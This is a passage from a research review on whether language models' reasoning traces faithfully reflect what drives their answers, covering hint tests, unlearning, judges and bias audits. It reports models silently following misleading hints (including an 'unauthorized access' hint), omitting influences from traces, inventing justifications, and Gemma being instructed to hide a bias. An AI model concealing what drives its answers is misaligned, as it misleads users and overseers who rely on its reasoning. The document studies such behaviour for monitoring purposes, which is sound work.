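Training a model to unlearn a step can damage it in general, so the researchers checked its answers to other questions from the same set. On average, at least 94.8% stayed the same, and accuracy on MMLU hardly changed. They then compared unlearning a step with inserting mistakes into the steps, using four small models and four sets of questions. Unlearning changed more answers in 12 of the 16 comparisons. On one set of science questions, it changed 64% of a Llama model's answers, while inserted mistakes changed 31%. But for Phi-3, on questions that require combining facts, unlearning changed only 22% of answers, compared with 50% for inserted mistakes.

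Unlearning can provide evidence that a model relied on the fact in a post-hoc step, even though the step would be classified as idle by the other tests. If a model already knows that metals conduct electricity and uses that fact before writing it down, deleting the sentence may do nothing, but making the model forget the fact may change its answer. A step that merely states the answer is a problem for the method, because training a model to assign a lower probability to "the answer is copper" will tend to make it less likely to choose copper, however it reached that answer. In an example from Tutek and colleagues, unlearning such a step did lower the probability of the answer.

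An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Tutek and colleagues list three possibilities: the unlearning failed, the model had another valid way to reach the same answer, or the trace was unfaithful. They therefore treat their score as a lower bound on faithfulness. They also had to restrict the test to questions the model answered the same way with and without a trace, which excludes cases where writing the steps changed the answer.

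### Testing only the correct answers

Some studies exclude cases for a different reason. Jia and Mu, for instance, inserted mistakes only into traces that had led to a correct answer, which makes the results easier to interpret because any wrong answer afterwards must be new. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) shows that selecting traces this way can also inflate the score.

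Let C be 1 if the model's original answer was correct and 0 if not, and let A be 1 if the model responds properly to an edit and 0 if not. The score over all cases is the average of A. The score over correct cases is the average of A × C divided by the average of C. Subtracting one from the other gives

gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

where Cov(A, C) is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to go together. The gap disappears if getting the question right has no connection with responding to the edit, or if the model gets everything right.

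Pan and Pan measured the gap on arithmetic problems whose correct answers a program could recompute after any edit. GLM-5.3 responded properly in 50.7% of 1,000 cases, but in 58.1% of those it had originally answered correctly. The gap was also positive for three other models, though for two of them it could be due to chance. Part of the gap arises because harder problems lower both accuracy and the response to edits. For GLM-5.3, the number of editable operations accounted for 42.8% of the gap.

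The formula holds for any study that filters in this way, but the 7.4-point figure may not apply to tests that edit a model's own trace. Pan and Pan edited the problem and gave the model the new version as a separate task. A and C therefore both record whether the model solved a problem, and a model that solves one version is more likely to solve the other. Their advice to test every trace where possible, and otherwise to state which ones were excluded, is still sound.

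### Which verdict each test supports

Lanham and colleagues presented their tests as ways to rule out particular failures, and acknowledged that they had no independent knowledge of how the model reasoned. Read in that way, the tests support the three verdicts to different degrees:

| Test | The step is idle | The step is wrong but used | The step misreports the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Some evidence, if the answer stays the same | No | No |
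| Inserted mistake | Some evidence, if the model doesn't correct the mistake | Shows that the model can follow a wrong step | No |
| Paraphrase | No | No | A hint of it, if accuracy falls |
| Filler | Weak evidence, if filler works as well as the steps | No | No |
| Repeated resampling | Stronger evidence, if the idea stays away and the outcome doesn't change | Only with a separate fact check | No |
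| Unlearning | No | Only with a separate fact check | Evidence against it, if the answer changes |

To show that a model used a wrong step, an investigator has to confirm that the step is wrong and show that the answer depends on it. The simplest way to show dependence is to correct the error and rerun the model. If correcting 14 cm to 13 cm changes the answer from 31 cm to 30 cm, the model used the wrong figure. The trace that gave a hypotenuse as 16 and later used 13 also contains a wrong step, but the model didn't carry it into its answer.

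A misreported cause is harder to establish, because it requires comparing the step with what caused the answer. In the loan example, if deleting the sentence about Samira Haddad's debts leaves the rejection in place, the sentence is probably idle, but the model may have taken her debts into account before writing it. Varying the debt ratio in her file, as before, is a better test.

### A trace that passes every edit test

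None of these tests is designed to find a cause that the trace leaves out. Consider an invented question about a shopkeeper who can afford only one repair this month. Her broken till loses $100 of sales a day. Her leaking roof spoils $50 of stock a day, and fixing it will cost $5,000 more if she waits until next month. Which should she repair first? Given only this, the model takes the $5,000 into account and picks the roof. An experimenter then adds the hint "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is the till", and the model writes:

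1. The till loses $100 of sales a day.
2. The leak spoils $50 of stock a day.
3. $100 is more than $50.
4. She should repair the till.

Suppose the model still picks the roof if it has to answer at once, even with the hint. Removing the whole trace or replacing it with dots then changes the answer. Changing $50 to $500 in the second step also makes the model pick the roof, while rewording the steps makes no difference. If repeated resampling keeps the comparison of daily losses out of the trace, the model picks the roof again. Step unlearning doesn't apply, because the answers with and without a trace differ.

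The professor's remark decided the answer by leading the model to compare daily losses and leave out the $5,000. These tests don't detect that influence. The trace does well on them because its factual statements are true and the model relied on them. A careful reader might notice that the $5,000 is missing, but wouldn't learn why the model left it out.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, gave models misleading hints and tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. When the hint had changed the answer, this probability rose during the trace in some small models trained on a stronger model's traces, even though the trace contained no mention of using the hint. If the hint had fixed the answer in advance, the probability should have been high before the first step. The written steps were therefore guiding the model towards the hinted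 answer. Macar and colleagues found a similar gradual effect when they moved parts of such traces into prompts without the hint.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that when QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, acknowledged a hint, the probability of the hinted answer was often high from the start and changed little. An edit test would probably classify those steps as idle, even though the model reported the hint correctly. Ranking traces by how much the answer depends on them could therefore place a trace that omits the model's use of a hint above one that acknowledges it.

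An experimenter could also insert a new sentence into the shopkeeper trace, such as "I should ignore the professor's opinion", and check whether the answer changes. But they would only think to write that sentence if they already suspected that the professor's remark had influenced the answer.

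## How is a suspected omission tested?

An experimenter who suspects the professor's remark led the model to choose the till can delete the remark and ask the question again. This is a paired-input test, in which a model answers two inputs that differ in one feature. If the answer changes, the feature probably influenced it, and the experimenter can check the trace for any mention of that influence. Researchers usually run the test with hints they wrote themselves, so they know in advance which influence to look for.

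### Counting the silent switches

A typical test uses hundreds of multiple-choice questions. The model answers each one without a hint, then again with a hint pointing to an option it didn't choose. The researchers keep the questions where the answer moved to the hinted option and discard the rest. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the remaining traces and decides which ones acknowledge the hint:

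acknowledgement rate = acknowledged switches to the hinted option / all switches to the hinted option

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. Adding the hint moves 200 answers to the hinted option and 80 to other options, and leaves 720 unchanged. If the reasoning traces for 50 of those 200 answers acknowledge the hint, the acknowledgment rate is 25%, and the other 150 traces are suspected omissions.

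Some of the 150 may be innocent, because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. The 80 answers that moved to an unhinted option suggest how often this happens. They cover two options, so if chance moves spread evenly, about 40 answers would have moved to the hinted option anyway. That leaves 160 switches due to the hint and a corrected rate of 50/160, or 31%. In general,

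corrected rate = uncorrected rate / (1 − q / ((n − 2) × p))

where n is the number of options, p is the share of questions on which the answer moved to the hinted option, and q is the share on which it moved to any other option. Here p is 0.20 and q is 0.08, so the correction divides 0.25 by 0.80.

Chance moves don't spread evenly across the other answers when the hint is correct, because correct hints are tested only on questions that the model first got wrong, and the model may get such a question right on a second try without help. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026) describes a replication on thirty models, run by an automated system at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The replication initially found that models acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. The researchers then repeated the questions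 that models had got wrong, without a hint, for a total of five attempts each, and dropped any that a model ever got right. The median difference fell to 19 points, so much of the original difference probably came from questions that the models could solve without help.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, correct for chance by taking the share of all questions on which the model silently follows the hint and subtracting how often it picks the same option without a hint. In the invented example, this would be 15% minus 4%, or 11 percentage points. They also use only questions that the model can usually answer, since a model with no idea of the answer may be more willing to take a hint. Yu and colleagues use open-ended questions, on which a model is less likely to produce the hinted wrong answer by chance.

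These corrections make the overall rate more accurate, but they can't be used to identify which 40 of the 200 switches were accidents. To establish an omission in a particular trace, researchers have to run both versions of the question many times, as Karvonen and colleagues did when they moved *Phineas and Ferb* down the list.

The test also excludes cases in which a hint changes the reasoning but not the answer. *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful*, a commentary on this research, points out that a hint can radically change someone's thinking even when they reach the same answer. For example, a model that was already likely to choose the till might stop considering the roof after reading the professor's remark, and the test would discard the case.

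### From biased examples to reasoning models

The method goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples with a pattern in the position of the correct answers, or a suggestion from a supposed expert. These features shifted the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models didn't mention the features in their explanations.

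In 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Some of their six kinds of hint were fairly innocent, such as a user's opinion or a black square beside the hinted option. Others were more troubling, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system and giving it the answer. Averaged over all six, Claude acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

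Anthropic illustrates the problem with a question about which of four things increases cancer risk. A hint points to the wrong answer, fish, and the model writes a long explanation of why fish is correct without mentioning the hint. The omission is clear if the model gives a different answer without the hint. It is harder to tell whether the explanation also misrepresents how the model decided. The model may have settled on fish before writing anything, or the hint may have shaped the written argument, which then led the model to fish, as in the shopkeeper example.

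The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing the hinted wrong answer. The models learned to choose it on more than 99% of prompts, but in most settings they acknowledged the hint less than 2% of the time. Anthropic notes that the tests were somewhat contrived, and that harder tasks might force a model to write down more of its reasoning.

### Newer models

Later studies cover many more models and report a much wider range of rates. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight (downloadable) models on 498 questions with similar hints. With the five hints that added text to the prompt, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think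 both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since 2025, and his judge may have accepted more as an acknowledgement. In the Redwood replication, R1 also acknowledged incorrect hints more often than the original study reported, and followed them far less often. The replication used the original wording of the hints, so wording can't be the whole explanation.

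Anthropic stated in documents accompanying its newer models that hint tests no longer worked, because these models rarely used the hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this. All thirty models tested followed some hints, although the newer Claude models did so less often than older ones. The GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints relatively often and rarely acknowledged them.

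How often a model follows hints doesn't predict how often it fails to mention them. Among the 11 models that Dhoot and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but was in the middle of the range for not mentioning them. GPT-5.5 was only moderately likely to follow a hint, but was the most likely not to mention it when it did. A low rate of silent switching can therefore mean either that a model rarely follows hints or that it usually mentions the ones it follows.

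Dhoot and colleagues also ran the test on successive training stages of one model, OLMo-3. After training on example responses, the model followed hints most often and acknowledged the largest share of those it followed. Its written reasoning often included the correct answer, the conflict with the hint, and the decision to follow the hint anyway. After further training on preferences between responses, it followed fewer hints but acknowledged a smaller share of them. It tended instead to argue for the hinted answer as though it were its own. These results cover only one family of models, but they suggest that a change in training can make a model less likely to follow hints but more likely to omit their influence when it does.

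### Cues that arrive through a tool

A model working as an agent reads emails, files and search results as well as the user's message, and any of these could influence it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACE-Eval to test for such influence. It uses questions with no objectively correct answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt contains a cue to the user's preference, which could be political or concern how expert an explanation they wanted.

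The researchers varied where the cue appeared and how explicit it was. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call that they had written into the conversation beforehand. An explicit cue summarized the preference, while an implicit cue consisted of the emails, notes or browsing history from which a reader could infer it. Each cue had the same wording in both places, so the wording can't explain a difference between the two.

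They then took the answers that matched the preference and measured how often the trace stated an intention to adapt the answer to it. All 15 open-weight models stated this intention less often for cues from tools than for cues in the user's message, and less often for implicit cues than for explicit ones. The gap between message cues and tool cues ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

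A low rate matters less if the model seldom follows the cue, so Gema and colleagues also calculated

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace states the intention)

Silent adoption is the share of all answers that follow the cue without the trace stating the intention to do so. If 50% of answers follow the cue and 40% of those traces state the intention, silent adoption is 0.50 × 0.60, or 30%. Silent adoption was higher for tool cues on every model, but the gaps were smaller on this measure, at 3 to 21 points. OLMo's large gap shrinks because the model rarely followed cues from tools.

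An answer can also match a preference by coincidence. To reduce such matches, the researchers excluded cases where the model took a firm position on the same question without a cue. Some coincidences probably remain. Their traces would state no intention to adapt, so they would lower the rate most where the cues had the least effect. That could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, since even the five largest models showed 6 to 17 points more silent adoption from tools.

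A reader might still notice that an answer is tailored to the user, whatever the trace contains. To test this, Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna look for tailored answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. Reading the trace as well as the answer raised the score by 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, gained about 0.02 from the trace in both cases.

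### What counts as acknowledgement

All of these rates depend on a judge's decision about what a trace acknowledges. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces from Young's earlier study. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of the traces. The second searched for the same phrases, then passed any trace without a match to a panel of three language models, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the trace gave the hint as a reason for the answer, and found that 69.7% did.

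The difference was largest for hints that appeal to social pressure:

| Hint | Phrases plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer that the grading program expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorized access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

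Changing the classifier also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the phrases and panel but seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The study has no human labels to show which classifier was right, and Young argues that the classifiers measure different things.

In one of his examples, a trace notes that the professor suggested B, then reports that careful analysis also leads to B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet doesn't, because the trace presents the analysis as independent. The model chose B only after seeing the hint, so the analysis probably wasn't independent. The trace mentions the professor's opinion but gives a misleading account of its role. The mention may be enough for an overseer who only wants a list of things to investigate, but not for someone relying on the trace to explain the decision.

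Sonnet was also sometimes too lenient. In one trace, the model wrote that answer D fitted "the expected format", and Sonnet counted this as acknowledging the answer key in the metadata, even though few readers would learn from that phrase that the prompt contained an answer key.

Even judges with the same instructions can disagree. In the Redwood replication, Claude 3 Opus found far fewer acknowledgements in R1's traces than Claude Opus 4.8 did, and its figure was close to the original 39%. The low rate from 2025 may therefore be partly due to the judge models used at the time. Raw agreement with human labels can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. When Zaman and Srivastava compared their judge with human labels on 100 traces, it agreed on 80. But only about 16 of those traces acknowledged the hint, so a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed on about 84.

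FACE-Eval is particularly strict because it requires a trace to state a decision to act on the cue. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses FACE-Eval with a judge that must also answer "not verbalized" whenever it is unsure. This rule suits a study that needs firm evidence of openness, but it will overstate the number of omissions. When the Redwood researchers removed a similar instruction from their prompt, however, most results moved by less than one percentage point.

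### The trace and the final answer

Many models write a long reasoning trace and then a separate reply to the user. An influence can appear in one and not the other. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized", in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint:

| Where the hint words appeared | Share of cases |
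|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

Someone who reads only the answers would miss most of these influences, but someone with access to the traces would find a mention in almost 88% of cases. The 55.4% are not clear omissions under this report's definition, because the trace mentions the hint, but they still matter to users, who often see only the answer.

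The 55.4% is weaker evidence of concealment than it may seem. In the models with the widest gap between trace and answer, the answer was usually a single letter, which leaves no room to mention anything. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, didn't mention the hint in any of its 819 answers. Some of the search words, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", are also common in ordinary reasoning. A trace is typically thousands of words long, so it is more likely than the answer to contain one by chance.

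Individual cases are more worrying. On a question about diabetic patients, DeepSeek-R1 noted in its trace that the medical evidence supported a different option from the hinted one, but its answer defended the hinted option with a physiological mechanism that appeared nowhere in the trace. A user who saw only the answer would take the invented mechanism for the model's reason.

According to *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, outsiders can read only a summary of the reasoning trace for the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, either the model or the summarizer may have left it out. This makes the low rates for the GPT-5.6 models hard to interpret, and the same is probably true of the result for GPT-5.5.

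### Is silence only compression?

Zaman and Srivastava accept that traces often leave hints out, and they found the same in their own tests of three small models. With the professor's hint on school science questions, gemma-3-4b switched 1,427 answers, and the judge found no acknowledgement of the hint in 1,181 of those traces. With the metadata hint, it found none in 2,272 of 2,282. They object that many of these omissions may come from compression rather than unfaithfulness.

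They reasoned that if a model leaves out a hint for lack of space, it should mention it in some of its other attempts at the same question. They sampled 128 traces per question and calculated faithful@k, an estimate of the chance that at least one of k traces acknowledges the hint. For a single question,

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that acknowledge the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The reported score averages this over questions.

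With the professor's hint, gemma-3-4b reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata hint or the black squares, extra samples made little difference for any of the three. The larger Qwen-3-32B improved with all three hints, though most with the professor's. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a person's recommendation, unlike a tag or a symbol, as worth acknowledging.

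A model can have a high faithful@k even if most of its traces don't mention the hint. If 40 samples switch to the hinted answer and four of them acknowledge the hint, faithful@1 is 0.10 but faithful@16 is 0.88. An overseer who reads one of these traces still has a 90% chance of getting one that doesn't mention the hint. Similarly, the bank's record of Samira Haddad's rejection would still omit her name, even if the model would have mentioned it on another run.

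Zaman and Srivastava consider the objection that faithful@k cherry-picks a few good traces. They reply that luck should produce similar growth for every kind of hint, whereas the curves for metadata stay flat. But the curves would also differ if the model acknowledged some hints more often than others. A model that mentions the professor in 10% of traces and the metadata in 0.1% would produce one steep curve and one nearly flat one. A rising curve also proves little by itself, because faithful@k can't fall as k increases.

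The judge also sometimes finds acknowledgements that aren't there, as it did in 11% of the silent traces among the 100 labeled ones. If it made these errors independently at that rate, a model that never acknowledged the hint would score about 0.84 at k = 16. The errors probably aren't independent, and the flat curves show that the judge didn't make them at that rate for every hint, but some of gemma's score may still come from them. The paper repeats its filler and unlearning tests on traces without any hint words, which guards against missed acknowledgements in those tests but not against false ones in faithful@k.

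Lack of space may explain some omissions in some models, but it is a poor general explanation. If models left out hints to save space, silent traces should tend to be shorter, but Anthropic found that they were substantially longer. When Gema and colleagues gave the two GPT-OSS models more room by raising their reasoning effort, silent adoption fell in every condition. The same kind of change made no detectable difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

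### A trace can carry a hint without naming it

Zaman and Srivastava make a stronger argument, about how the hint affects the answer. It could change the answer directly, with the trace playing no part, or it could change the trace, which then changes the answer. They separated the two routes with causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect between a direct path and one that passes through an intermediate variable, in this case the trace.

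To measure the direct effect, they added the hint to the question but kept the trace that the model had written without it. For the indirect effect, they left the hint out of the question but inserted the trace that the model had written with it. If p(question, trace) is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = average of p(hinted question, original trace) − p(original question, original trace)

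indirect effect = average of p(original question, hinted trace) − p(original question, original trace)

In a hypothetical example, the model gives the till a probability of 10% when the professor's remark affects neither the question nor the trace. Adding the remark to the question alone raises the probability to 30%, a direct effect of 20 percentage points. Keeping the original question but using the trace affected by the remark raises it from 10% to 45%, an indirect effect of 35 points. The two effects need not add up to the effect of changing both at once.

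For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models, even though the researchers used only traces that didn't mention the hint. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for gemma-3-4b on two sets of questions, and smaller for Llama-3-8B on two. With metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits the idea that a model can copy the answer from a tag and justify it afterwards. The black squares mostly affected the answer through the trace.

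Part of the indirect effect may be trivial, because some traces state their answer, and a model that reads "the answer is C" is likely to choose C regardless of the argument. But the result agrees with the gradual build-up found by Lewis-Lim et al. and Macar et al., so it is reasonable to conclude that many silent traces do affect the answer.

That is a good argument against the claim that the written steps are fake, and Zaman and Srivastava also found that many traces that don't mention the hint pass the filler or unlearning tests. But it doesn't rule out omission. The professor influences the answer through the shopkeeper trace, yet a reader can't learn from the trace that the professor mattered. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates the two problems by calling an unmentioned hint a "completeness failure". In its experiment, a model trained on a small arithmetic task with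 hints that were right 75% of the time increasingly followed the wrong hints while seldom mentioning them. Four changes to the training method each made mentions substantially more frequent, so the omissions were not an unavoidable result of compression.

### What should the trace have mentioned?

Showing an omission, unlike testing a stated step, requires a standard for what the trace should have included. It isn't enough to show that a feature changed the answer, because most parts of a question affect the answer. Suppose a question says that a shopkeeper can afford only one repair. Changing "one" to "two" would change the answer, but nobody would fault a trace for not saying that the model relied on the word "one".

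Hint tests avoid most of this difficulty by using influences that plainly should not decide the answer. If a hidden tag determines a model's answer to a biology question, almost any reader would want to know. FACE-Eval has less obvious cases. A model that notices from a user's notes that they are a beginner and simplifies its explanation is probably doing what the user wants, and few people would expect a record of that decision. It is more troubling if the model changes its political recommendation after reading the same user's emails. FACE-Eval's overall rates combine both kinds of case.

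One possible standard is that a trace should contain enough for a reader to predict the answer. Zaman and Srivastava point out that a trace could meet this standard and still leave out the hint. The shopkeeper trace does this, since anyone who reads that $100 is more than $50 can predict that the model will choose the till. A stricter standard would require the trace to report any influence that would make the reader trust the answer less. That would cover the professor's remark and Samira Haddad's name, but it depends on the reader, since a bank's auditor and a software engineer debugging the loan system would list different influences.

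The standard must also set how specific the report has to be. Suppose the trace includes "the question suggests the till", without mentioning a professor. If the suggestion would have changed the answer no matter who made it, that report is adequate. If the model would have ignored the same suggestion from a student, the professor's status was part of the influence, and the trace omits it. To tell these cases apart, testers need another pair of inputs, one with the suggestion coming from a professor and one with it coming from a student.

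## Where do the candidate influences come from?

Experimenters who plant a hint know what to look for in the trace, but an auditor reviewing Samira Haddad's rejected loan application doesn't. Someone has to suspect that her name affected the decision before anyone will think to test it by changing the name to Emily Clark.

Candidate influences can come from earlier studies, people who know the field, a second model or the audited model itself. Researchers can also search a model's activations for them. The auditor can check any candidate, whatever its source, with a paired-input test. Auditors lose only the time spent on the test if a suggestion is wrong, but they won't test an influence that nobody suggests.

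### Earlier studies and expert knowledge

Many audits of hiring models take their candidate influences from research on human employers. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that résumés with names common among white Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied the same idea to models that decide whom to interview. They changed the names on real résumés to signal race and gender, and told the models not to discriminate.

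With short, simple prompts, the models showed little racial or gender bias. The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of applicants. The models now favored Black applicants over white applicants and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. The researchers had considered race and gender as possible influences from the start, but would have dismissed them if they had tested only the simple prompts.

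A list based on research into discrimination would include Samira Haddad's name but probably not the order of the fields on the form, because nobody has had much reason to suspect that field order sways human loan officers.

### From 30 applications to a list of candidates

Arcuschin and colleagues used a second model to propose candidates. Their method first converts each application into a set of numbers that represents its meaning, then uses these numbers to sort the applications into 10 clusters. The second model, OpenAI's o3, reads three applications from each cluster, 30 in total, and lists features that might sway a decision, with instructions to consider what a "malicious or biased human" might use without admitting it. It doesn't see the audited model's answers or traces, so a misleading trace can't affect its list, but it also can't use the decisions as clues.

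For each feature, o3 also writes one edit that strengthens it and one that weakens it. GPT-4.1-mini applies both edits to each application, which produces pairs that should differ only in that feature. GPT-5.2 then rates up to 100 sampled pairs, and the method keeps the feature only if little else changes in at least 75% of them.

This check removed 235 of 556 candidates. One pair was meant to vary the prestige of a job applicant's school, but it compared a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college, so a model could reasonably have preferred the first applicant for the higher degree. Edits that lengthened a résumé also added accomplishments. Dropping such pairs prevents false conclusions, but it also left some proposed influences untested, including résumé length.

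The method next removes any feature that the audited model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its traces for the unedited applications. On the loan task, this removed between 53 and 86 of the 152 remaining candidates, depending on the model. The method later applies the same 30% limit to pairs where the decision flipped.

This filter can also drop a feature that did affect the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes wrote in its trace that an applicant's background was "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The model that checks the traces may count this as citing the background, and the method then drops the feature.

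### When a difference counts

For the remaining candidates, the method compares the audited model's decisions on the two versions of each application. Only pairs with different decisions provide evidence of an influence. Suppose an auditor tests 2,500 pairs that differ in the applicant's name. In 150 pairs the model approves only Emily Clark's version, in 90 it approves only Samira Haddad's, and in the other 2,260 it makes the same decision on both. The approval rates differ by 60/2,500, or 2.4 percentage points.

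If the name made no difference, the 240 flips should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction. Here it is 60²/240 = 15. A statistic at least this large would occur by chance with a probability (p) of about 0.0001.

That would be strong evidence if the name were the only candidate. But an auditor who tests 100 irrelevant features at the usual 5% threshold should expect about five to pass by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, the threshold is 0.0005 and the name passes. With 1,000, the threshold is 0.00005 and the name fails, although it would pass if the 240 flips had split 152 to 88.

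They ran into this problem when they tested 281 candidate influences on loan decisions by the small model Gemma-2-9B, including the demographic features that an earlier study had examined in debates and career advice. Presenting the applicant as a woman raised approvals by 2.2 points, with a p-value of 0.003. This would have passed on a list of 16 candidates, but with 281 the threshold was about 0.0002. None of the other demographic features passed either. Gender may have had a real influence that was too weak to detect among so many candidates.

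To save money, the method tests each candidate in stages, starting with about 200 pairs and roughly doubling the number each time. It drops a candidate early if its chance of eventually passing, estimated by simulation, is less than 1%. It can also accept one early, but only on much stronger evidence. With 100 candidates, the threshold halfway through the data is below one in a million. Stopping early saved about a third of the cost.

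The full study cost $5,043, of which $3,512 went to the audited models' responses to the edited applications and only $1.19 to o3's proposals. Almost all the cost of adding more candidates would therefore come from testing them.

### What the pipeline found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The pipeline reported 52 influences that the traces mostly left out, with effects of between 1.5 and 6.0 percentage points. These are some of them:

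| Task | Model | Change to the application | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Fluent Spanish added | +4.0 points |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Flawless English instead of frequent errors | +4.8 points |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal instead of casual wording | +4.4 points |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority instead of majority ethnicity | +6.0 points |
| Admissions | QwQ-32B | Female instead of male applicant | +6.0 points |

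All the reported gender effects favored women, and all the reported race or ethnicity effects favored minorities. In one pair of applications, a janitor with a stated income of $156,564 applied for a loan to buy a motorcycle. Claude rejected the version that described him as Caucasian, calling the income exceptionally high for a janitor in its trace and raising the possibility of fraud. It approved the version that described him as African American, calling the same figure a strong income.

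The 52 results don't represent 52 separate influences, because o3 often proposed the same idea in several forms. In hiring, for example, six of the reported features were versions of gender, which the edits signaled through names, pronouns or words such as "male". The 95% confidence intervals for 17 of the 52 results include zero, even though these effects passed a strict test. This is probably because the researchers calculated the intervals with a formula for two independent groups, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide.

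A list of influences found in one task may not reveal omissions in another. The list from the loan task included formal wording and flawless English. In hiring, formal wording had no significant effect. Flawless English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, but the model cited it in the traces for 79% of responses, so it wasn't an omission.

The Spanish result shows where human judgment can help. QwQ-32B might have favored applicants who speak another language, or it might have associated Spanish with an ethnic group. Adding Spanish to more résumés wouldn't show which explanation is right. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which studies how models work out hidden rules, describes the same problem: an investigator who only tries cases that fit a guess may never learn that it is wrong. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore also tested French, German and Mandarin, on 200 applications and four other models.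 Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, French and German had almost no effect, and Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. These results are weak evidence for the ethnicity explanation, because none of the effects passed the full test.

### What a second model doesn't propose

Arcuschin and colleagues tested how many hidden influences the pipeline would catch by planting some. They told Gemma 3 27B to approve or reject loans according to a particular feature and never to mention it. They repeated this for 20 features in both directions, and the pipeline found 34 of the 40 biases, or 85%. In the six it missed, it detected an effect but misclassified the traces as citing the feature.

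The 85% measures only how well the pipeline tests candidates, because the researchers chose the 20 features from the pipeline's own earlier proposals. How often o3 would have proposed a bias that someone else had chosen is unknown. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that "biases that the LLM does not think to propose will not be tested", and suggest adding candidates from human experts.

They also ran the loan task five times on Gemma 3 12B. The pipeline found a gender effect in all five runs but an effect of minority ethnicity in only two. A single run can miss an influence that another would find, though some of these misses may come from the strict statistics rather than from the proposals.

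A second model may also have blind spots. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) tested a system that proposed hypotheses about a dataset altered so that remembered facts would no longer fit. Over time, the model kept proposing ideas from its existing knowledge, and a smaller share came from the data. Most proposals failed, and those that held up came from the data. In the loan audit, o3 had even less information because it saw no decisions. It could draw on what people have written about human prejudice, which covers names well, but a quirk specific to one model would be much harder to guess.

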